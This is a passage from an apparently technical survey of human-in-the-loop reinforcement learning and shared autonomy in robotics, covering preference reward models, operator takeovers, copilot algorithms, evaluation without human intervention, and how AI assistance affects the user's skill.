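A person who would struggle to score an attempt out of ten can often say which of two attempts was better. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, note that early methods typically turned such answers into a reward with the *Bradley–Terry model*. Let $R(\xi)$ be the total reward that the model assigns to an attempt $\xi$. The probability that the person prefers attempt $A$ to attempt $B$ is

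$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

If $A$ scores 1 more than $B$, this gives $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The result depends only on the gap, so adding 5 to both scores doesn't change it. The formula is the maximum-entropy model from inverse reinforcement learning with only two trajectories to choose from.

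The developers usually represent $R$ with a neural network, called a *reward model*, and adjust it to make the person's answers as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is $-\log P$ of the attempt the person chose. If the model scores $A$ 1 point higher than $B$, the loss is 0.31 when the person chooses $A$ and 1.31 when the person chooses $B$. An occasional odd answer does limited harm. If people choose $A$ in 73 of 100 similar comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is still about 1. A consistent bias is more serious because the model learns it. For example, if the annotator always prefers attempts that look smooth on camera, the model will give higher scores for smoothness even if the task doesn't require it.

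The reward model then takes the person's place:

1. The agent makes some attempts, and the person compares pairs of them.
2. The developers fit the reward model to the answers.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, taking its rewards from the model. Nobody needs to watch.
4. The developers may collect comparisons of the improved agent's attempts, refit the model and continue.

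A few hours of human judgement can in this way supply rewards for a far longer period of practice. The drone that learned to fly a loop in simulation from preferences used comparisons, and so do many developers of chat models. The weak point is step 3. The algorithm searches for whatever the model scores highly, which may be behaviour unlike anything the person compared. The model's scores there are guesses. Step 4 can correct them, but it requires the person to come back. (Mo and colleagues also mention newer methods that skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons.)

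### Takeovers

Ratings and comparisons come after the agent has acted, which can be too late for a robot that is about to bend the pins of a circuit board. An operator who takes over can prevent the damage and also show the robot a way out. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called HIL-SERL on this idea, and much of the 2026 work uses it as a baseline. Training goes as follows:

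1. The operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. A classifier trained on these gives a reward when the task is complete and nothing otherwise.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations. These go into a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps from which the agent learns.
3. The robot attempts the task. When it gets stuck or is heading for trouble, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse.
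4. The operator's steps go into both the demonstration buffer and a second buffer of recent experience. The robot's own steps go only into the second.
5. The learning program draws half of each batch of training data from each buffer and updates the policy while the robot carries on.

Corrections therefore carry more weight in training than their number would suggest. But unlike in DAgger and its descendants, the policy doesn't simply copy them. For each stored step, the program moves its estimate of $Q(s, a)$ toward

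$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the state that followed and $a'$ is the action the current policy would choose there. It then shifts the policy toward actions with higher estimates. A correction is evidence about what happens after an action, and the policy can move away from it if something else works better.

The tasks included fitting memory and a solid-state drive into a motherboard, assembling a shelf and a car dashboard, passing an object between two arms, and flipping an object in a pan. Most took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, though fitting a timing belt onto pulleys took 6. After training, the robots succeeded in every evaluation trial, with 100 trials per task except for the complete shelf, which needed several policies in a row and had 10. Imitation policies, in most cases trained with a comparable number of corrections, had an average success rate of 49.7%. The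 HIL-SERL policies were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies, which suggests they were not only copying the operator.

Live corrections mattered much more for some tasks than for others. Luo and colleagues trained some policies with 200 demonstrations and no takeovers. These policies succeeded in 48% of trials at inserting memory, 0% at assembling the dashboard and 100% at flipping the object. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robots failed completely on all three tasks. For knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, the researchers used no live corrections even in the main system, because nobody could usefully take over in the middle of a whip stroke.

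### Imperfect operators

The Jenga robot shows one limit on what an operator can correct, but operators also make ordinary mistakes. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot in 24 training runs, and used a separately trained value function to score the robot's situation before and during each takeover. Just before a takeover, the robot's latest action was usually no worse than at other times, but its progress over recent steps had stalled or reversed. On average, the corrections were worse than planned demonstrations by the same kind of people, and worse than the actions of a well-trained policy.

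Even a perfect correction can lead the robot to overvalue the mistake that came before it. Suppose the robot drifts off course, the operator takes over, and the task succeeds 20 steps after the robot's first mistake. With a discount factor of 0.97 and a reward of 1 for success, the mistake gets credit for a return of $0.97^{20}$, or about 0.54, although the robot would have failed alone. This is one reason Luo and colleagues advise HIL-SERL operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task themselves.

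*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACT, a method that corrects the credit assignment directly. PACT uses the demonstrations to train a model of task progress, then looks for a drop in progress before each takeover. If the action the robot would have taken has a higher estimated value than the operator's action, PACT lowers the learning targets for the steps leading up to the takeover, with the largest reductions close to it. On five real tasks, PACT's average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL.

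A blunter remedy is to penalize the robot for the takeover itself. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) subtracts 0.05 from the reward for the robot's last step before a takeover, 0.03 from the one before that and 0.018 from the one before that. Its system also differs from HIL-SERL in that it keeps a cloned policy fixed and learns only a correction to add to that policy's actions. When fitting a peg into a hole, the full system reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it had reached only 92% after 30 minutes.

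Both remedies assume that the operator was right to step in. This assumption is compatible with Teegavarapu and colleagues' findings, since a correction can be far from ideal and still be better than what the robot was about to do. But an operator who steps in needlessly would teach the robot to avoid good behaviour.

Q-OIL relies less on the operator's judgement. It adds a bonus to the operator's actions so that the robot will explore them. It keeps this bonus out of the value estimates for earlier steps, because otherwise it would reward the mistake that caused the takeover. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus has less effect and the task reward determines what the robot learns. When Teegavarapu and colleagues used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained policy for a two-armed robot, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 trials, while the best comparison method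 never succeeded.

Mo and colleagues treat each takeover as evidence that the operator preferred one action to another. Their OHP-RL system pulls the policy toward the operator's action and away from the rejected one, and the pull weakens as the policy's own choice improves. They tested it on a sandbag-moving task with deliberately crude help, in which the operator only moved the arm out of danger and did not guide it toward the goal. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, while that of SiLRI, a method that relies more on copying corrections, fell from 66% to 30%. Using poor corrections carefully can therefore limit the loss, but the quality of the help still matters.

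*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human actions to mark out a region of reasonable behaviour. The policy can choose the action with the highest estimated value within that region, with no penalty for differing from the operator, and training pushes it back if it goes outside. On five real tasks, the robots reached 90% success on their own after 18 to 63 minutes of active training.

Making better use of corrections may matter more as robots become harder to steer. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, treats data from human takeovers as mixed in quality from the start.

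### Reducing the operator's work

HIL-SERL needs a skilled person to watch the robot throughout training. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this job. Its program estimates how much each action advances the task, adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate, and multiplies the total by the amount of the task remaining. If the result stays high, the program takes over. It searches a memory of earlier interventions for a similar situation, finds a better state that the robot later reached from there, and uses a recovery policy to steer toward that state. The human operator handles the remaining cases.

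Researchers tested UniIntervene on picking out an eggplant from other objects, inserting a tube, inserting a memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. Average success was 88% with UniIntervene, 81% with HIL-SERL, 77% with HIL-SERL plus an existing method for predicting failures, and 54% with a large pretrained policy fine-tuned on 20 demonstrations per task. The operator controlled 14.6% of training steps with UniIntervene and 34.3% with HIL-SERL.

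Deng and colleagues summarise this as 57% fewer human interventions and 8.6% higher success than HIL-SERL. The 8.6% is a relative increase, from 81 to 88 successes in 100 evaluation episodes (20 per task), and a gap that small could easily be luck. The reduction in human work looks more reliable. In a follow-up by some of the same researchers, with a partly different set of tasks, UniIntervene again needed far less human control than HIL-SERL (18.8% of steps against 54.0%), but both averaged 83.7% success.

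That follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (2026) by Lin, Deng and colleagues, reduced human control to 0.77% of steps and raised success to 89.7%. A scheduler learns to choose among the robot's policy, a controller that steers back to a demonstrated path, and a program built from task-specific movements. It receives a small penalty for choosing the controller or the program. The robot still got help for 56% of its training steps. Success fell to zero on both tasks that the researchers tested without the task-specific program, so some of the operator's work has probably moved to whoever supplies that program.

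The table compares the 2026 methods with HIL-SERL, using each team's own measurements of HIL-SERL. The averages in the last two rows are calculated from individual task results.

| Source | Success with HIL-SERL | Success with the new method | Human-controlled training steps, HIL-SERL → new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 81% | 88% | 34.3% → 14.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | 83.7% | 89.7% | 54.0% → 0.8% |
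| Liu and colleagues | 58.0% | 82.5% | 47.1% → 32.3% |
| Mo and colleagues | 50% | 79% | Lower, but no average given |
| Iavorskaia and colleagues | 56% | 97% | Generally lower, but no average given |

HIL-SERL scores much lower here than the 100% its developers reported. The tasks are different, and some of the training times were much shorter. Iavorskaia and colleagues allowed 45 minutes for the cable tasks on which HIL-SERL scored zero. Teams also have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own. I trust the direction of these differences more than their size.

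### How to show that the person is no longer needed

Researchers usually offer two kinds of evidence that a robot can now work alone. One is that the intervention rate falls during training. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), for example, tracks it over the last five episodes:

$$\rho_k = \frac{\sum_{i=k-4}^{k} u_i}{\sum_{i=k-4}^{k} T_i}$$

Here $u_i$ is the number of steps the operator controlled in episode $i$, and $T_i$ is the episode's total length. The other kind of evidence is an evaluation of the finished policy in which the operator never takes over. The same paper separately reports the converged policy's success rate.

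A falling intervention rate is encouraging, but a robot with a low rate can still depend completely on its operator. Suppose each attempt takes 200 steps, and the operator spends 4 of them fixing the robot's grip. The intervention rate is 2% and every attempt succeeds, but if the robot can't fix its grip by itself, its success rate without the operator is zero.

As with the orchard drone, the rate also depends on the person, and it can fall because the operator has become tired, more trusting or more willing to wait. If people mostly step in when progress stalls, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found, a robot that makes quick, confident mistakes may trigger fewer takeovers than one that hesitates.

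The success rate during training is also a poor substitute for a test without human intervention, because it includes attempts that the operator rescued. For this reason, Luo and colleagues say in their HIL-SERL study that the imitation baseline's true success rate was probably lower than its training curve. Mo and colleagues found that some baselines looked competitive during parts of training on the sandbag task. When they tested every method without human intervention, HIL-SERL succeeded in 16% of trials and OHP-RL in 68%.

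Lin and colleagues' towel-folding results show that the operator's share of control during training can be a poor guide to how well the finished policy performs. With HIL-SERL, the operator controlled 77% of the training steps, yet the finished policy succeeded in 75% of trials. With UniIntervene++, the operator controlled none, and the policy still failed in 15%. Their system avoids part of this problem during training by regularly making the robot work for a while without its automated helpers. If the robot makes enough progress, the next unassisted periods become longer.

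A good evaluation without human takeovers fixes the policy, the starting positions and the definition of success in advance. Iavorskaia and colleagues used the same 50 starting positions for every method and repeated each training run three times. The definition of success affected the results on their task of fitting a lid into an opening. HIL-SERL succeeded in 84% of trials if the robot had to insert one edge first, as intended, and in 100% if pushing the lid straight through also counted. An operator who was present might have objected to the pushing, since it could damage the parts.

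The number of trials matters too, because a robot that succeeds in all of $n$ trials could still have a failure rate of up to roughly $3/n$, at the usual 95% level. HIL-SERL's 100 successes out of 100 are compatible with a failure rate of about 3%, which would mean about 30 failures a day on a production line that makes 1,000 insertions daily. Twenty successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of about 14%. These estimates also apply only to conditions like those in the test, and Luo and colleagues did not test HIL-SERL in unstructured surroundings.

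It is fair to test these robots without letting the operator take over, because their goals were fixed and the operator supplied only skill. The same test would be unfair to the camera-pointing drone, which would lose the pilot's knowledge of the target as well as the pilot's help with flying.

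## Why does shared autonomy still need the user after training?

The camera-pointing drone needs its pilot on every flight because only the pilot knows which object it should face. In 2015, Shervin Javdani and colleagues described this kind of dependence mathematically by treating the user's goal as a part of the state that the agent can't observe, and each of the user's commands as evidence about that goal. Reddy and colleagues used this description as the starting point for their own method.

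### The goal as a hidden part of the state

In this description the full state is a pair $(s, g)$. The agent's actions change $s$, which includes the drone's position, while the goal $g$ stays the same for the whole episode. The reward depends on both. The agent observes $s$ and the user's command $a^h$, but not $g$. Because part of the state is hidden, the problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP.

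A command carries information because people with different goals tend to give different commands. Let $\pi_h(a^h \mid s, g)$ be the probability that a user with goal $g$ gives command $a^h$ in state $s$. If the agent has this user policy and a list of possible goals, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal after $t$ commands:

$$P(g \mid \text{commands so far}) \propto P(g) \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi_h(a^h_i \mid s_i, g)$$

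Suppose the target is either a chair on the left or a door on the right, and both are equally likely. A pilot who wants the chair presses "left" on 80% of steps, and one who wants the door presses it on 30%, perhaps by mistake or to correct an overshoot. After one press of "left", the probability of the chair is $0.8/(0.8 + 0.3)$, or about 73%. After three presses in a row, it is about 95%.

Training can improve this calculation in two ways. The agent can learn how people steer, so that it can infer more from each press, and it can learn which goals are common. If pilots choose the chair nine times out of ten, an agent that always turned to the chair would usually be right. But it would be wrong on every flight to the door, and it could not learn to identify those flights from more training on past ones.

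The agent also has to decide how to act while it is still unsure of the user's goal. Many early systems waited until one goal was clearly the most likely, then helped with it. Javdani and colleagues instead used *hindsight optimization*, which scores each action by how well the rest of the task would go for each goal if the goal became known after the next step. It averages these scores, weighted by the goals' probabilities, and picks the action with the best average. If a user wants one of two mugs on the same high shelf, the robot can start raising its arm before it is clear which mug. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, credit the method with making assistance possible even when confidence in the goal is low.

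### Blending the two sets of commands

A simpler approach is *policy blending*, which Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, describe for robot arms. The robot predicts the user's goal, computes the movement $P$ that it would make toward that goal, and mixes it with the user's command $U$:

$$(1 - \beta)\,U + \beta P$$

Here $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the robot's share of control. To predict the goal, the robot compares the user's path so far, plus the best way to finish from there, with the best path from the start. If the user has taken a large detour for someone who wants the box, the box is probably not the goal. (This is the maximum-entropy model of human choice again, applied to destinations.)

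Dragan and Srinivasa argue that $\beta$ should depend on how good the prediction is, but leave open how strongly. An aggressive robot takes a large share of control even when its confidence is low, and a timid one takes a small share even when its confidence is high. In their tests, users preferred aggressive help on tasks that were very hard to do under direct control, and timid help when the robot had predicted the wrong goal. On easy tasks opinions were split, because some people would rather stay in control than finish slightly sooner.

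Farhadi and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about how useful help is, that the best $\beta$ is lower when the goal is less certain and higher when the surroundings leave less room for error. Their system learns $\beta$ from the probabilities of all the goals rather than only that of the most likely one. They also show that using all the probabilities has no advantage if every goal calls for the same amount of help, which fits the example of the two mugs.

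Blending works only if the user's and the robot's commands can be averaged and the average is itself a sensible command. If the user steers left around a post and the robot steers right, averaging their commands can send the robot into the post.

### The 2018 algorithm

Hindsight optimization requires, in advance, a model of how the environment responds to actions, a list of the possible goals, and the user's policy. Reddy and colleagues wanted an assistant that needed none of these. They call the user the *pilot* and the assistant the *copilot*.

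They first join the user's input to the agent's observation. If $s_t$ is what the agent's sensors report and $u_t$ is the input from the user, the agent learns from

$$\tilde{s}_t = \begin{bmatrix} s_t \\ u_t \end{bmatrix}$$

The drone's learning program receives the pilot's current command along with the ten numbers that describe the flight. It handles the command exactly like a reading from another sensor.

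The two-part reward in the camera-pointing task is an example of a general split:

$$R(s, a, s') = R_{\text{general}}(s, a, s') + R_{\text{feedback}}(s, a, s')$$

$R_{\text{general}}$ covers things that are good whatever the user wants, such as flying slowly and upright. $R_{\text{feedback}}$ depends on the user's private goal, so the developers have no formula for it, and the agent only receives its value, typically once at the end of the episode. This split reduces the user's work because the agent can practise general flying skills alone in simulation, and the user only has to judge each flight.

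The agent then learns $Q(\tilde{s}, a)$, which depends on the user's command as well as the situation. In Q-learning, each recorded step moves the estimate toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\tilde{s}', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward for the step and $\tilde{s}'$ is the observation that followed. The feedback signal is how the user's commands acquire a meaning. Suppose a pilot tends to press "left" when the landing site is to the left. Flights on which the agent went left after such presses end in the success bonus more often, so the estimated value of going left rises whenever the observation includes a left press. At no point does the agent need a list of landing sites.

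To make this workable with people at the controls, the researchers updated the neural network only between episodes, because updating it at every step can make the controls lag. They also used Q-learning, which can learn from actions the agent would not have chosen, so they could let the user decide part of the time.

### Which action to run

An agent that always took the action with the highest $Q$ would often ignore the user's command. The researchers wanted to avoid this because people steer by watching the effects of their actions. If pressing "left" has no visible effect, the user's next command is likely to be worse, and the agent loses the information it relies on.

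Their rule discards the actions that are much worse than the best one and runs whichever remaining action is closest to the user's. Let $Q'(\tilde{s}, a)$ be the value of an action minus the value of the worst action, and let $a^*$ be the best action. An action is acceptable if

$$Q'(\tilde{s}, a) \ge (1 - \alpha)\, Q'(\tilde{s}, a^*)$$

The parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far below the best action's score an acceptable action can fall. The table applies the rule to a spacecraft with a main engine and sideways thrusters, using made-up values and $\alpha = 0.6$. The best action scores 50 after the subtraction, so an action must score at least $(1 - 0.6) \times 50 = 20$ to be acceptable.

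| Action | $Q$ | $Q'$ | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, engine on | −10 | 50 | Yes |
| Right, engine on | −25 | 35 | Yes |
| Left, engine off | −45 | 15 | No |
| Right, engine off | −60 | 0 | No |

Suppose the pilot chooses right with the engine off. This action is unacceptable because the craft would drop, so the program replaces it with the acceptable action that matches the most parts of the command. Right with the engine on matches one part and left with the engine on matches none, so the craft goes right and fires its engine. The pilot still sees it respond to the steering. If the pilot had chosen right with the engine on, the program would have run that action unchanged, even though left has a higher value.

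The agent has full control when $\alpha = 0$, because only the best action is acceptable, and the user has full control when $\alpha = 1$, because every action is acceptable. Subtracting the worst value matters when the values are negative, as they are here. Without it, the threshold would be $0.4 \times (-10) = -4$, which is higher than the value of even the best action.

However, the subtraction means that one disastrous action can make the agent accept other bad ones. If the worst action had a value of −1,000 instead of −60, the threshold would be 396 and the other three actions would score between 955 and 990. All three would then be acceptable, including left with the engine off, even though that action's own value had not changed.

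### Three ways to read the user

What the agent receives as $u_t$ depends on how much the developers know in advance. In most of their experiments, Reddy and colleagues assumed the least prior knowledge and passed on the pilot's raw command, so the network had to learn to interpret it.

If the list of possible goals is known, the developers can record the user pursuing each one and train a separate network to predict the goal from the states and commands so far. The agent then receives the predicted goal as $u_t$.

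If they also have a model of how the user behaves, they can calculate the goal with Bayes' rule. The 2018 implementation took its user model from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with $Q_g$ as the value of an action for goal $g$:

$$\pi_h(a^h \mid s, g) \propto e^{Q_g(s, a^h)}$$

The researchers trained $Q_g$ separately and chose the most probable goal at each step. Inverse reinforcement learning used in training produces a reward function that the agent can keep. Here, inverse reinforcement learning runs again during every flight, and the goal it infers is out of date when the next flight starts.

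In a simulation with a slow-reacting pilot, Bayesian inference of the pilot's goal worked best and raw commands worked worst, though the size of the benefit depended on $\alpha$. The inference assumes a nearly optimal user, and this assumption fitted the simulated pilot well because it was an expert apart from its slow reactions. The assumption might fit a real user with odd habits much less well, and the inference could then settle on the wrong goal. The raw-command version does not rely on this assumption.

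### Results with simulated pilots

The main test was Lunar Lander, a video game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags without crashing. The game places the flags at random, and the pilot could see them but the copilot could not. Reddy and colleagues built three imperfect simulated pilots. The *slow* pilot was an expert that had an 85% chance of repeating its previous action at each step. The *error-prone* pilot was an expert that acted at random 30% of the time. The *directional* pilot fired a sideways thruster toward the flags but ignored gravity and never used the main engine.

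| Pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.6% | – | 15.6% |
| Slow | 15.0% | 28.7% | 75.0% | 18.6% |
| Error-prone | 15.0% | 24.0% | 70.0% | 16.0% |
| Directional | 0% | 6.0% | 100% | 65.0% |

Together, the slow pilot and its copilot succeeded 28.7% of the time, more than the 17.6% their separate success rates add up to. The pilot knew where to land but reacted too slowly to fly well, while the copilot could fly but had no information about where to land. Their combined rate was still far below the 72% achieved by an expert pilot with normal reactions.

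The best value of $\alpha$ was about 0.5 for the slow and error-prone pilots, whose actions were often worth following. For the directional pilot it was 0, which gives the agent complete control over the actions. The agent still needed that pilot, because the thruster commands were its only clue to where the flags were.

### Does the copilot need to train with its own user?

The researchers also trained copilots with one pilot and tested them with another, over 100 episodes for each pairing. The figures are success rates.

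| Copilot trained with | Directional pilot | Slow pilot | Error-prone pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pilot | 2% | 29% | 4% |
| Directional pilot | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| Slow pilot | 0% | 31% | 23% |
| Error-prone pilot | 10% | 38% | 21% |

A copilot trained without a pilot helped the slow pilot about as well as one trained with that pilot (29% success against 31%), though with 100 episodes each, differences of about ten points could be chance. But the same copilot was nearly useless to the directional pilot, which succeeded in 2% of episodes with it and 46% with a copilot trained with that pilot.

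The likely reason is that the two pilots need different things. The slow pilot already steers toward the flags and mostly needs someone to keep the craft stable, which a copilot can learn alone. The directional pilot only points, so the copilot has to learn what the pointing means. A copilot that trained with nobody pressing anything had no chance to learn this. (The directional pilot's 46% is also far above the 6% in the first comparison, so these figures depend a lot on the training settings.)

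The slow pilot's copilot could be trained without the user, unlike the directional pilot's, but both copilots needed a pilot during the flight to find the flags.

### Results with people

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander for 30 episodes alone and 30 with a copilot, with the order balanced so that practice did not favour either condition. The copilot had first trained alone and then on data from the human pilot. The researchers strengthened the spacecraft's legs because the original game was too hard for people. They set $\alpha$ to 0.6 while the player was pressing a key and to 0 otherwise, so the copilot flew by itself whenever the player let go.

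Every participant landed successfully more often and crashed less with the copilot than without it. The teams also succeeded more often than the copilot alone, but they crashed more often too. An agent that doesn't know where to land can avoid many crashes by not seriously trying to land, and in the simulations the lone copilot neither crashed nor reached the flags in about 82% of episodes. A pilot who heads for the flags takes on the risk of landing, and with $\alpha = 0.6$ some of the pilot's poorer actions still get through. The players said that the copilot was good at preventing crashes but somewhat inconsistent, and that it slowed the descent too much.

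Four people flew the real drone for 20 episodes alone and 20 with the copilot. They saw only the drone's camera view, which made the target object easy to find and the landing pad hard to find. They rarely reached the pad alone but did so consistently with the copilot. Again, the teams succeeded more often than the copilot alone but also crashed more often. Crashes included landing off the pad or leaving the area. Reddy and colleagues call the evidence from four people mainly anecdotal.

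The four pilots gave commands at a steady rate throughout the flight when flying alone, but with the copilot they first turned the drone toward the target and then mostly let the copilot fly. The copilot had no memory of earlier commands, but it may not have needed one, because once the camera faced the target, the drone's heading recorded the pilot's choice. In tasks where the robot's position doesn't preserve the choice, the agent has to remember it, and the researchers list memory among the things their method still lacked.

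A user may therefore be needed on every run, but only for part of it. In the system described in *I See What You Want* (2026), a person starts a task by remote control, and a model infers from the video so far what the person is trying to do and describes it in words. When control switches to the robot, this description becomes the instruction for a *vision-language-action model*, a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot then finishes the task by itself.

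### Steering a pretrained robot model

Vision-language-action models might need a user for different reasons than the 2018 copilot did. The copilot could get the target only from the pilot's steering, while these models accept a written instruction at the start. But they often fail when objects or layouts differ from their training data.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, let a user correct such a model with a gamepad while it works. They leave the model unchanged and mix its movements with the user's, as in policy blending. When the user isn't touching the controls, the robot's share $\beta$ is 1. When the user is, they compared three rules:

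- **Takeover:** $\beta = 0$, so the user has full control.
- **Equal blending:** $\beta = 0.5$.
- **Agreement:** $\beta = 1/(1 + e^{-6\cos\theta})$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the user's movement and the robot's.

Under the agreement rule, the robot's share of control is almost 1 if it and the user are moving the same way, 0.5 if they are moving at right angles, and almost 0 if they are moving in opposite directions. A user who strongly disagrees can therefore reverse the robot with almost no opposing input from it.

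Fourteen people tried the system in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup.

| | Robot alone | User alone | Agreement | Equal blending | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 65.5% |
| Success, real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% | 77.4% |
| Time under user input, real arm | 0% | 100% | 43.0% | 45.4% | 44.3% |

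On the real arm, users succeeded more than twice as often with takeover as they did alone, and they were active less than half the time. They watched the arm through a webcam, which made direct control harder than it would have been in the same room. In simulation, equal blending was no better than the user alone, probably because one task required the user to make long movements directly against the robot's, and opposite movements largely cancel out when mixed equally.

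The user's help mattered more when the robot did badly by itself. In simulation, when an object was moved at least 15 cm from its usual place, the robot's success rate fell to 22.9% by itself but stayed above 93% when experienced operators helped it under either of the two blending rules. On CALVIN, a simulated kitchen benchmark, the model completed 91.3% of subtasks by itself, and help on 13.7% of steps raised this only to 94.9%.

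Unlike the camera-pointing pilot, the SAPS user was needed mainly to make up for the robot's lack of skill, as the pilot was in the almond orchard. In most of these tests, the robot had an instruction that described the goal but couldn't carry it out reliably in that setting. Zhou and colleagues list the need for an operator at test time as a limitation of their system, and a better pretrained model might reduce that need. *Assistron* (2026) also combines user commands with an unmodified pretrained model, but it applies the commands within the model's process for generating movements.

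Some users may want to stay involved even when they don't have to. Zhou and colleagues also tested the system at home with a man with quadriplegia who was very experienced at controlling robots. On the real arm, shared control was 15.5% faster than direct control and had the same success rate, but he still ranked direct control first and found it less work. He was only one person and had no training with the new system, but his preference is consistent with the split opinions Dragan and Srinivasa found on easy tasks.

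### Letting the user control only the style

Some people want influence over a robot even when it can do the task without them. In *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots*, Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues (2024) present ACORD, a method in which the robot completes a known task by itself while the user adjusts how it does so. For example, a user might want a dishwashing robot to slow down for a favourite mug.

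During training, ACORD gives the policy one or more extra inputs between 0 and 1, which later become sliders, and changes them at random. The agent gets a penalty if it fails or stops making progress. Otherwise, its reward depends on how well a second network can infer the slider setting from the agent's behaviour. To earn that reward, the agent must behave visibly differently at different settings while still doing the task. Nobody has to be present for this training, but the designers must decide in advance which aspects of the behaviour people will want to adjust.

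In the user study, 23 people each had a robot arm paint a heart and a house with three kinds of control. With ACORD, people used two sliders to control the height and angle of the brush. With shared autonomy, they steered the height and angle directly, with some assistance. With the fixed styles, they chose one of six before the robot started. Of the participants, 82% agreed that they had control with ACORD, 73% with shared autonomy and 30% with the fixed styles. Most (83%) preferred ACORD to the fixed styles, although the fixed styles demanded much less mental effort and reproduced the outlines most consistently.

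Some people used the shared-autonomy controls in an unplanned way to paint polka dots. They lifted the brush, then let go so that the assistance brought it back down. The dots were bad tracing but presumably what these people wanted at that moment, and their input was the robot's only evidence of that.

If the ACORD user walks away, the robot still finishes painting the heart at the last slider setting. It needs the user only if the task is to paint the heart the way the user likes it that day.

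### What assistance does to the user's skill

A system that needs its user at test time can also change how that user behaves. In shared control, people may not be able to tell which part of a good result came from them. For example, a driver may learn that turning late is fine if the car corrects a late turn without the driver noticing.

Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, designed assistance that tries to teach as well as help. It estimates the "learnability" of each state as the difference between the expected reward with assistance and without it:

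$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{assisted, from } s] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{alone, from } s]$$

The difference is small where the user already does well or where even assistance doesn't help, and large where the user could do much better. The system scores several possible paths on their average learnability and expected reward, then steers the user toward the best one. It also reduces its share of control in more learnable states. For example, if its normal share is 0.8 and the learnability, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is 0.5, its share drops to 0.4.

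In Lunar Lander, the researchers compared Proximal State Nudging with the 2018 algorithm by Reddy and colleagues, using simulated students that learned as they played. Both groups of students performed similarly with assistance, but those trained with Proximal State Nudging did better without assistance. This isn't surprising, since Reddy and colleagues designed their algorithm to make the team perform well, not to teach the pilot.

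The more important evidence comes from two driving-simulator studies of 30 people each. Each study had three groups of ten, which practised with ordinary blending, with the new method or alone. Everyone drove unassisted before and after practising.

On a two-mile racetrack, practising alone improved unassisted lap times the most. The new method improved them about five times as much as blending did, and drivers using it had fewer than half as many collisions during practice as those who practised alone. Practising alone did less for smoothness and similarity to an expert's driving, perhaps because those drivers concentrated on speed. In parallel parking, blending was the safest way to practise, but the new method led to the largest improvements. When the car started at an unfamiliar angle, the gain was more than seven times that from blending.

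These sessions show that ordinary blending can hold back learning, but at about an hour each, they were much too short to test whether experienced drivers lose skills they already have. Srivastava and colleagues do cite evidence of such losses in aviation, driving and surgery.

Experiments outside robot control also suggest that AI help can leave people doing worse on their own. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and people who put in more independent effort improved more. People chose whether to ask, so some of this difference may be due to existing differences between those who asked and those who didn't. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 305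 people solved fraction problems, and the AI group had help with the first 12. Once that help was removed, the AI group solved fewer problems than the control group and gave up more often. However, more people may have dropped out of the control group, which could exaggerate the gap.

A user who is needed to specify the goal is not necessarily a good backup for the flying. With the camera-pointing drone, a pilot who lost skill would still know the target but would be less able to land if the copilot failed. The four pilots in that study could rarely land without the copilot even at the start.

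## What decides whether the person can leave after training?

An agent can need a person at test time because it lacks *information* that the user has, as the camera-pointing drone did. It can also lack *competence*, as the orchard drone did, or *authority*, if a law or an employer requires someone to approve what it does. The same person may be needed for all three reasons, but each has a different remedy. More practice can make the agent competent, and whoever made the rule can grant it authority. Training can also give it information, but only if the information will still be true when the agent does its work.

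### The value of the user's input

Missing information matters to the extent that the agent would do better with it. Let $\theta$ be what the user knows and the agent doesn't, such as the target of the flight, and let $u$ be the user's input. The value of the input is the best expected reward with it minus the best expected reward without it:

$$\text{Value} = \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a;\theta) \mid u]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a;\theta)]$$

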